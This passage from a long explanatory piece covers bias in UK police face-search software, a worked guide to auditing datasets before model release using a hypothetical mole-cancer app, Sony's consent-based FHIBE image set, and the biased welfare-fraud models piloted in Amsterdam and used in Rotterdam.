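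More recent figures also suggest that police did not return to the higher threshold. UK forces ran 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 14% at that threshold. The recent figures come from *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software.

### The arguments over continued use

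The police argue that face search is fast and helps them solve serious crimes. The Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which face search cut identification time from about fourteen days to minutes. It can also help identify missing people and the dead. On this view, a wrong candidate does little harm, because two people check each match and police treat it only as a lead. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

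That record is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't cover people whom police questioned or investigated without arresting them, and nobody knows how many there were. These people may also not know that a face search was the reason.

Pete Fussey, a professor who previously reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. "Convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights," he told Wilding and Boffey. Civil liberties groups called for the technology's rollout to be paused, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Some of the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee local forces criticised the technology's "concerning in-built bias" in a statement from their association, the APCC (2025).

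Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner at the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before. She called this "disappointing", since the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Police chiefs had known for more than a year by then. During that time, the regulator couldn't question the decision to restore the lower threshold, because it didn't know about the bias.

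There is a reasonable case for using biased software until a replacement is ready, especially if the alternative is to leave serious crimes unsolved, but it depends on people catching the software's mistakes. The laboratory's test didn't include the human checks, so it doesn't show how well they work. The checks may be least reliable when they matter most, because the software picks the closest lookalikes from millions of photographs, and people are also likely to confuse those faces.

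### What inspectors found in 2026

When the Home Office published the test results, it asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used face search. The inspectors reported on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's coverage, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". (RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, is the police term for searching with an existing picture.)

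Some investigators acted on a possible match without making enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made the software less reliable. CaraComp adds that police didn't always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

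These findings weaken the main defence of the lower threshold. The Home Office said in 2025 that the manual safeguards had always been in place, and police had reissued their guidance after the test. A year later, the inspectors still found officers who didn't understand the most basic rule. Their report doesn't show that such lapses were common. But the doctors who used the hospital risk score corrected little or none of its bias, so the police would need to measure how many false matches their staff catch before relying on their checks.

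### The replacement

The replacement was not yet in general use by early December 2026. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national face-matching service. In December 2025, the department planned to try it in police work in early 2026 and expected it to become operational that year. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that forces will be able to roll it out "from next year", meaning 2027.

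The Home Office now describes the new algorithm as "without bias". Earlier, it claimed only that police can use the algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance, which is easier to defend. A test with only 60 Black women, like the Cognitec test, could miss a small disparity.

The narrower claim is also weaker than it seems, because at a threshold of 0.85 the differences in Cognitec's false positive rates were too small to be statistically significant as well. Police gave up a stricter setting because it produced too few leads. If Idemia's algorithm returns too few correct matches at its fairer settings when the probe is a poor picture from a real crime, forces will have the same reason to lower the threshold again.

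The government also plans a law that would require independent testing of police technology for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a system that breaks the rules. Testing alone was not enough in 2024, when the police restored the lower threshold despite having the results of an independent test. A watchdog could have challenged that decision if someone had told it about the results.

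## How to audit a dataset before a model is released

The UK police learned from a test of the finished product that their face-search software was biased, but the test couldn't identify the cause. A dataset audit examines the data for gaps, wrong labels, proxies and other sources of disparity. Developers can run one before they release a model, and can start before they train it.

Suppose a company wants to build a phone app that predicts whether a mole is cancerous. It has 20,000 photographs of moles, each from a different patient. A cancer hospital supplied 12,000 of them, and its doctors labelled 40% of these as cancerous. A general skin clinic supplied the other 8,000, of which 5% are cancerous. The company will train its model on 80% of the photographs and keep the rest as a test set.

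### Recording where the data came from

The company should first write down where the photographs came from and what it plans to use them for. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard document for this, named after the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet covers why people created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, how they will share it and who will maintain it.

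Answering these questions would reveal two problems in the mole dataset before anyone looked at a photograph. The hospital and the clinic both used specialist skin cameras, while the app's users will have only their phones. The clinic's labels are also less reliable than the hospital's, because its doctors usually judged moles by eye, while the hospital confirmed its diagnoses by examining tissue under a microscope.

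Gebru and colleagues advise dataset creators to read every question on the datasheet before they collect any data, when they can still change their plans. They also want creators to write the answers themselves, because an automatically generated datasheet wouldn't make them think about their choices. When the researchers tried early versions with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions, which were in a separate section, so the researchers moved those questions into the other sections.

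*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a datasheet for every training dataset, with an explanation of how developers handled missing values. In the bank example, later users would have learned from the datasheet that a script had deleted borrowers with blank credit histories. But a datasheet contains only what its writers know and are willing to disclose. Gebru and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove what is in a dataset, so the company still has to check the data itself.

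### Counting people and cancers

Next the company counts the patients in each subgroup and in combinations of subgroups, then counts the cancers among them.

| Patients | Photographs | Malignant | Malignant, in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20,000 | 5,200 | 1,040 |
| Lighter skin | 19,200 | 5,160 | 1,032 |
| Darker skin | 800 | 40 | 8 |
| Women over 60 with darker skin | 120 | 6 | 1 |

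Only 40 of the 800 photographs of darker skin show cancer, compared with 5,160 of the photographs of lighter skin, so the model has few examples of cancer on darker skin to learn from. Matching the dataset to the population wouldn't solve this if 4% of the app's future users have darker skin, because the dataset already has that proportion.

To make this table, the company needs each patient's skin type, which it may not have, just as many product teams lacked demographic data. The clinic's overall figures might show that few patients have darker skin, but not how many of those patients' moles were malignant. Someone would then have to judge skin type from the photographs, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with politicians' portraits.

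### Checking the labels

To check the labels, the company can ask other doctors to relabel some photographs without seeing the original answers. It should draw equal numbers from each subgroup, since a random sample of 400 would include only about 16 patients with darker skin. If the new doctors disagree with the original labels for 5% of lighter-skinned patients and 14% of darker-skinned ones, the labels for darker skin are less certain, but the company still can't tell which doctors are right.

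Tissue tests would settle many of these cases, but doctors take tissue only from moles that worry them. If they overlook cancers on darker skin, photographs of those cancers stay in the dataset as "benign", and a second group of doctors may make the same mistake. A model that also makes it will then be scored as correct on those photographs. The company could catch some of these errors by checking which patients with "benign" moles later returned with cancer.

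Wrong labels may also be concentrated in a subgroup that nobody thought to check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of chest X-rays labelled "no finding" on the basis of doctors' reports. The label was wrong about equally often for each race and sex, but more often for patients over 80.

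Accurate labels can still measure the wrong thing, as cost did in the hospital risk score. Gulamali and colleagues built a tool, AEquity, to detect this problem. It trains a small model to compress and reconstruct the records of one group of patients, and measures how quickly the model improves as it receives more records. If the result differs between Black and white patients with the same label, the label may be identifying different kinds of patient in each group.

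Researchers tested AEquity on insurance claims from 1,024 patients, using the three labels that Obermeyer and colleagues had compared. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the two groups' scores differed by 0.47, on a scale where a difference of 1 means one group needs twice as many records as the other. When the label was the number of chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

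An audit of a small sample could therefore have raised doubts about using cost as the label before anyone built the full model. But Gulamali and colleagues already knew which label was better and included it in the comparison. AEquity can compare labels, but someone with medical knowledge has to suggest them.

### Searching for shortcuts

A model may also learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with the illness. If the cancer hospital puts a ruler beside each mole to track its growth, the model could learn to associate rulers with cancer and miss cancers in phone pictures without one. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a real skin-image dataset with this problem. Its pictures came from two clinics with different cameras and different rates of cancer, and one clinic regularly used rulers.

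Doctors' pen marks can have the same effect. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a model that learned to associate these marks with cancer and produced 40% more false positives on pictures with them.

Both articles report on G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. According to *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), the tool examines every attribute in a dataset's records, such as the patient's sex or the clinic. It measures how much the attribute reveals about the label and how easily a model can detect the attribute in the input.

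The answer to the first question is the attribute's utility:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Y is the label, A is the attribute, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the mole dataset 26% of photographs are malignant, which gives an entropy of 0.83 bits. For someone who knows where each photograph was taken, the average uncertainty falls to 0.70 bits, so location has a utility of 0.13 bits. If 27% of men's moles and 25% of women's were malignant, sex would have a utility of less than 0.001. (G-AUDIT also corrects for chance and rescales the scores, so that an attribute that matches the label perfectly gets 1.)

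An attribute with high utility can become a shortcut only if the model can detect it in the photograph, because the finished model receives no other input. G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the photographs. It divides the dataset into several parts and predicts the attribute for each part after training on the others. Detectability is the amount of information these predictions give about the true attribute.

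In the mole dataset, a model could guess that a photograph came from a hospital just by recognising cancer, since most of the cancer photographs did. G-AUDIT avoids this by training one model on malignant photographs and another on benign ones. It doesn't separate the labels when the label is a later consequence of what the data describe, such as a patient's death, because doing so could create a false association. For example, if serious wounds and a disease are unrelated but can both kill, then among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had the disease.

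An attribute that scores high on both measures may be a shortcut or a real sign of illness. A mole's ragged edge could score as high as a ruler, so a doctor has to decide which attributes the model should be allowed to use.

### What G-AUDIT found

Drenkow and colleagues tested the tool on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with each image labelled malignant or benign. They left out images with missing attributes.

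| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's original dimensions were the most likely shortcuts, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions before the test, but a model could still predict the original height from traces in the picture.

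Utilities of about 0.05 are low on a scale that goes up to 1. To find out how much harm attributes with such low utilities could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and linked it to cancer about as strongly as these attributes were. They trained a model on the marked images, then tested it on images where the link was reversed, so that the mark pointed to the wrong answer every time. The model's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random malignant image higher than a random benign one, fell by about 0.2. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. This is a worst case, since the mark was easy to see and such a link is seldom completely reversed between real clinics.

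The team also tested 5,201 passages from medical notes, labelled by whether a doctor's wording stigmatised the patient. In two of the three tasks, medical specialty was more informative about the label than race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat female or Black patients differently, because all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

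The third test used the records of 34,386 intensive care patients to predict who would die. Many of the most detectable attributes were gaps in the records, such as a missing temperature. A gap may reflect which tests the staff ordered, and another hospital may order different ones.

These tests identify what a model could exploit, and Drenkow and colleagues present the results as hypotheses to investigate. Some evidence suggests the hypotheses are good. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, reports, based on results from hundreds of trained models, that this version reliably found almost invisible artificial marks.

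G-AUDIT can't find an attribute that nobody recorded, such as rulers in the ISIC test. It can also miss the kind of gap that caused trouble in face analysis. Skin colour had a utility of zero in ISIC, meaning it gave no information about whether a mole was malignant. A model would therefore gain little by using skin colour as a shortcut, but it could still be bad at recognising cancer on darker skin because it had been trained on few examples. The company needs its table of counts as well as G-AUDIT.

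Fixing a shortcut can mean losing much of the data or having to collect more. The mole company could discard malignant hospital photographs until only 5% of the hospital's pictures were malignant, the same share as at the clinic. The location would then no longer help predict the label, but the company would lose about 4,400 of its 5,200 photographs of cancers. It would do better to collect more photographs of cancers from general clinics, preferably taken with phones.

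### Training a trial model

Some faults appear only when a model learns from the data, so the company should train a trial model and compare its errors across subgroups. For a cancer app, the most important error is a missed cancer. The test set contains only eight cancers on darker skin, but the company can test on all 40 in the dataset by dividing it into five parts and training five models, each tested on the part left out of its training.

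Even 40 test examples of darker skin are too few to measure a model's error rate precisely. If the model misses four of them, the measured error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. If the error rate for lighter skin were 5%, the company couldn't tell whether the two groups really differed.

Statisticians plan for this by calculating how many cases they need. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (its significance level). The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

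n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power.

| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | about 75 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |

With 100 cases in each group, the company would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting that one group's error rate was twice the other's. A very large comparison group would help a little, but the smaller group would still need around 200 cases.

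When measuring the rate of missed cancers, only cancers count as cases. Since 5% of the photographs of darker skin are malignant, the company would need about 8,600 of these photographs to get 430 cancers, and it has 800. The shortage is worse where groups intersect. The dataset has only six cancers among women over 60 with darker skin, so no analysis of it can show whether the app works for them.

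Testing many subgroups makes the problem worse. If the company tests 20 subgroups that don't differ, it should expect one false alarm. It can guard against this by requiring stronger evidence for each subgroup, but then it needs about 820 cases per group to tell a rate of 5% from a rate of 10%.

When a subgroup is too small to test, the company should report that. It should then collect more cases, combine similar subgroups, or keep the app from giving verdicts to people in that subgroup.

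### An image set made with consent

Developers of face and body software have the same difficulty finding enough people to test on. To help them, Sony's AI research division built FHIBE, the image set made with its subjects' consent. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, describe it as a test set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas.

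Three data vendors recruited people online to send in pictures of themselves. The participants signed consent forms and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph. They can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep their payment. If they do, Sony promises to look for replacements. The team also used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates.

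Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks, such as finding a face or checking whether two pictures show the same person. The largest disparities were between groups defined by several characteristics together. The worst-served group varied from model to model, so a developer can't rely on somebody else's results.

The detailed labels also helped the researchers look for causes. Three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", and the researchers linked this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer might therefore do better to train the model on varied hairstyles than to collect more pictures of women in general. However, the researchers inferred the hairstyle explanation from patterns in the errors and didn't retrain a model to confirm it.

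In another test, models that detect people were more accurate for darker skin on the FHIBE image set but for lighter skin on the FACET image set. For one of the models, the number of visible body parts affected accuracy. The researchers found no significant difference by skin tone among pictures that showed most of the body. Developers who used only one of these image sets could have reached the wrong conclusion about which group the models detected less accurately.

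General-purpose models also showed biases. When Xiang and colleagues asked one such model, BLIP-2, what crime the person in a picture had committed, it gave offensive answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

FHIBE's size limits what it can show. Combining age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, far short of 430. The shortage is worse than those counts suggest because participants sent in about six images each on average, and six pictures of one person provide less information than pictures of six people. When comparing the best- and worst-served groups, the team used only groups with at least ten people. Many models also did better on FHIBE than on pictures from the web, probably because its subjects tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the picture, so error rates in ordinary use may be higher.

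### What consent cost

Sony's team paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept just over a third of them. The team rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking the project's rules, and 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because it suspected the sender wasn't the person in the picture.

Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost another $450,000 or so. The total comes to about $74 per published image, excluding the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who spent at least part of their time on the project over two to three years. Companies that train models on millions of images couldn't easily pay that much for each one, but a test set can be far smaller.

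Vendors may have unintentionally encouraged some of the fraud by offering more money for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people. This gave others a reason to send in strangers' photographs. The images the team removed were more likely to show older or lighter-skinned people, so removing them to protect consent also changed the mix of people in the dataset.

Outside developers also can't use FHIBE to check whether a model works worse for disabled people. Participants could report a disability or pregnancy, but Sony published only totals for these to protect participants' privacy.

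### Why curators fall short

Few dataset builders have Sony's budget. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind, and found that lack of money was a problem at every stage. One curator had trouble finding medical experts to label X-rays and other scans, even when offering $75 or $100 an hour.

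Developers can't always buy the data they are missing. One curator found plenty of web images from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from the Middle East and Africa. Another wanted pictures from very small regions, where the team might have had to give people smartphones to take the pictures. Some of the curators doubted computer-generated data could fill such gaps, because a generator trained on the existing data can repeat its stereotypes.

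Checking labels by group was also difficult, because vendors often refuse to reveal who their labellers are, and in some countries it may be illegal to ask about parts of their background. Curators who did find varied labellers could lose the benefit by taking a majority vote, which one curator said can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective questions. A majority vote is reasonable for whether a mole is malignant, since that has a correct answer. For a question such as whether a joke is offensive, a curator should keep each labeller's answer so that later users can see whether groups disagree.

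Privacy law stopped one team from releasing a medical dataset in France. Others reduced their legal risk by publishing links to images instead of the images, but links break. If one group's pictures disappear faster than another's, a balanced dataset becomes unbalanced. Curators would have to keep checking and replacing the pictures, and they found it hard to get funding for that.

Zhao and colleagues interviewed dataset curators, mainly from North America and Europe, who had all tried to build a fair dataset. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about curators who have not tried to, and who may never have looked for these problems.

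Documentation is often incomplete too. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Because popular datasets affect more models, a simple average would make the problem look worse than it is. But *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 18% of 321 descriptions identified who had produced the original data, which is one of the first things an auditor needs to know.

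### Do audits lead to fairer models?

There is little direct evidence that datasheets or audits make finished models fairer. Gebru and colleagues reported that Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying out datasheets in their product teams by 2020, but these trials aren't evidence that the companies' models improved. Boyd (2020) wrote in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* that it was still unclear how developers would use such tools, or whether the tools would help engineers find and address ethical problems.

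Researchers could test the effect of audits by giving some teams an audit and others none, then comparing the disparities in their finished models. For products already on the market, the results needed to measure disparities are often missing. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 FDA-cleared AI devices to registered trials that followed patients forward in time. Most of the available studies had small, uniform patient groups and limited comparisons between subgroups.

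Gulamali and colleagues used a tool called AEquity to decide which chest X-rays to add to a training set. Depending on the illness, it recommended either more X-rays from one racial group or a balanced mix. They report that following these recommendations reduced the gap in AUC between Black and white patients by 29% to 96.5%.

The percentages sound better than some of the results behind them.

| Finding on the X-ray | White patients, before | Black patients, before | White patients, after | Black patients, after |
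|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

For atelectasis, the model improved for Black patients without getting worse for white patients. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model got worse for white patients. For consolidation, the model got worse for everyone, even though measured bias fell by 29%.

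The benefit also depended on the model, and the two widest gaps hardly changed with a larger, more accurate one. The gap for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, fell from 0.074 to 0.070, and the gap for consolidation fell from 0.053 to about 0.051. The researchers also drew their extra X-rays from an existing collection, which is much easier than finding new patients.

These experiments show that an audit can lead to better choices of data, at least for some illnesses and models. They don't show how often real teams would act on an audit's results. The European Union requires some developers to examine their training data, but a team that finds a gap still has to pay to fill it.

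An audit's results may also not hold for new users. Lab Manager reports that MIT researchers retrained medical image models to make them fairer, but the disparities reappeared when they tested the models on patients from other hospitals. The mole company should expect a similar problem when phones replace clinic cameras. It would have to repeat its subgroup tests on phone pictures from the people who will use the app, probably in a small pilot. Amsterdam used a pilot to discover bias in a welfare model that had passed its pre-launch checks.

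## Amsterdam's welfare model: checked before launch, biased in the pilot

Amsterdam spent several years building Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested it for bias, corrected the bias it found and tried the model on real applications in 2023. In this pilot, the model wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch citizens more often than foreigners, the reverse of what the first tests had shown. The city then abandoned the model.

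Much of what is known about the model comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city shared the model and its documentation but couldn't legally share applicants' records. Officials therefore ran the reporters' tests and sent back the totals. They couldn't exactly reproduce some of the city's earlier results, so small differences in the figures mean little. Even this much access is unusual, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in real use exist so far.

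### How the model worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures reported in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and be right more often. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess.

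The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The label was whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes.

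They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates how much each fact adds to or subtracts from the score, so staff can see why an application scored high. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One employee would then check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would make the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register.

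### The city's measure of fairness

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the "false positive share", which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. The false positive rate divides the same number by only the people in the group who did not need investigating. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first version of the model.

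| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, which shows that fairness measures can conflict. The city rejected that measure as too focused on efficiency. The measure it chose also had a practical advantage, because investigators can calculate it by checking only the people the model flags.

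However, the city's measure made the disparity look smaller. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, but the gap was 70% when counting only people who didn't need investigating. The figures imply that officials had judged 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones to be worth investigating, which left a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants whom the model could wrongly flag. If officials had judged some of those people unfairly, the city's measure still counted flagging them as correct.

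### The first test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

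To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, which means making some records count more than others during training. The method comes from Kamiran and Calders, in *Data preprocessing techniques*. Each record gets the weight

weight = expected number of such records / actual number

where the expected number is how many there would be if the label had nothing to do with the person's group. Suppose a city has 1,000 past investigations, 600 of people with a Western nationality and 400 of people with a non-Western one. Half of all the applications were investigation-worthy, so we would expect half in each group.

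| Nationality | Label | Actual records | Expected records | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Investigation-worthy | 250 | 300 | 1.20 |
| Western | Not worthy | 350 | 300 | 0.86 |
| Non-Western | Investigation-worthy | 250 | 200 | 0.80 |
| Non-Western | Not worthy | 150 | 200 | 1.33 |

A mistake on a record with a weight of 1.33 counts 1.33 times as much as an ordinary one, so the algorithm gives more priority to avoiding it. In the weighted data, exactly half of each group is labelled investigation-worthy, so nationality no longer helps to predict the label. The labels stay the same, and the finished model doesn't need nationality as an input.

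Kamiran and Calders say only that a model trained on reweighted data is likely to discriminate less. The weights remove a pattern from old records, but new applicants may not follow that pattern. The weights also balance the labels, whereas Amsterdam wanted to balance wrongful flags. The city therefore had to test whether the correction worked.

The change seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city said in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

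But the correction substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap too. The city hadn't included parenthood in its bias analysis.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing nationalities wouldn't guarantee fair treatment of subgroups such as migrant women. Even if the city also checked for bias against migrant women, the model might still be unfair to those in certain postcodes. As in the mole dataset, each further division leaves fewer people to test the model on.

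### What happened in the pilot

The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, although Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants.

Sources disagree about the model's accuracy. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. According to a summary on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so nobody could compare the two during the pilot. Both probably relied on caseworkers'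 earlier results, which may be why they reached different conclusions.

The city couldn't determine from its evaluation whether the model discriminated. Its project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about one more year to test and improve the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, had set the condition that the city be able to rule out unintended discrimination, and he stopped the project in November 2023. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

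### Why the earlier tests missed it

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. It may have happened because live applicants differed from the people in the training data. More than half of the training records were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens when the share of true positives in each group changes but positive and negative cases otherwise look the same as before. They prove that each group's false positive rate stays the same, while selection rates and precision can change. Amsterdam's measure can change too, because

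false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

where p is the share of the group that needs investigating. Suppose p is 50% in one group and 60% in another, and the false positive rates are 30% and 37.5%. Both groups have a false positive share of 15%, so the model passes the city's test. If p falls to 10% in both groups, the shares rise to 27% and about 34%. The model wrongly flags far more people, and the groups are no longer equal.

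This could help explain why the model flagged too many people, which Lighthouse Reports says the city could easily have fixed by raising the threshold. It doesn't explain why the pilot was biased against Dutch applicants. In this example, the group with more positive labels in the old data ends up worse off, and in Amsterdam that group was non-Dutch applicants. Something else probably changed as well, such as which facts tended to go with a faulty application.

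Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the model scored 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, making the women's risk 22% higher. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in six. If the figures were 30% and 36.6%, it would occur about one time in 200. The same 22% could therefore be weak or strong evidence of bias, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged.

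The labels were another weakness, because they covered only people whom officials had chosen to investigate. Suppose two groups have equally many faulty applications. Officials investigate 100 people from group A, only on strong evidence, and find problems in 60 cases. They investigate 100 people from group B on weaker suspicions and find problems in 30. A model trained on these records would rate group A as twice as risky, although the groups differed only in how much evidence officials required before investigating.

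Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so the records would have included more people from these groups who had done nothing wrong. A model trained on these records would rate men and non-Dutch nationals as riskier, as the first version of Smart Check did. This is only a plausible explanation for the first bias, and it doesn't account for the reversal.

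Testing on more records of the same kind can't solve this problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may misrepresent a model's performance. A city would have to investigate a random sample, including people nobody suspects, to find out how many faulty applications each group submits.

Officials can also judge people unfairly once an investigation has started. Hart van Nederland's *Mogelijke discriminatie bij UWV* (2026) covers reports that the Dutch benefits agency UWV fined people with bicultural surnames more often and more heavily. UWV says the analysis behind the reports doesn't yet support any conclusions. If the reports are right, a model trained to predict those fines would rate people with such surnames as higher risks.

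### Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. It ranked everyone on welfare in the city, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and, because of a mistake by the city, its training data. About half the people in the data had broken the rules, deliberately or not, compared with about 21% of the recipients the city had investigated at random. Age affected the scores more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. But the data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880. The city could have found this gap before training the model by counting the records by age.

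The reporters also changed everyone's language skills in copies of the data and ran the model again. It flagged people about 2.2 times as often with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. The reporters couldn't calculate error rates for each group, because the city withheld the labels.

The way Rotterdam chose people for its training data could also have created false patterns. The city had investigated some of them because of anonymous tips, and others because it was checking a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If tips uncovered more fraud and more often concerned women, the model would learn to associate women with fraud.

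Rotterdam's developers had written a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody used it. Reviewers raised concerns before the journalists published their findings in 2023. According to a government answer to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, the city's auditors examined the model first. The Rotterdam Court of Audit then examined it and pointed to language skills as a possible proxy for ethnicity. The city suspended the model in 2021, after internal assessments found bias it couldn't remove.

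### The objection to having a model at all

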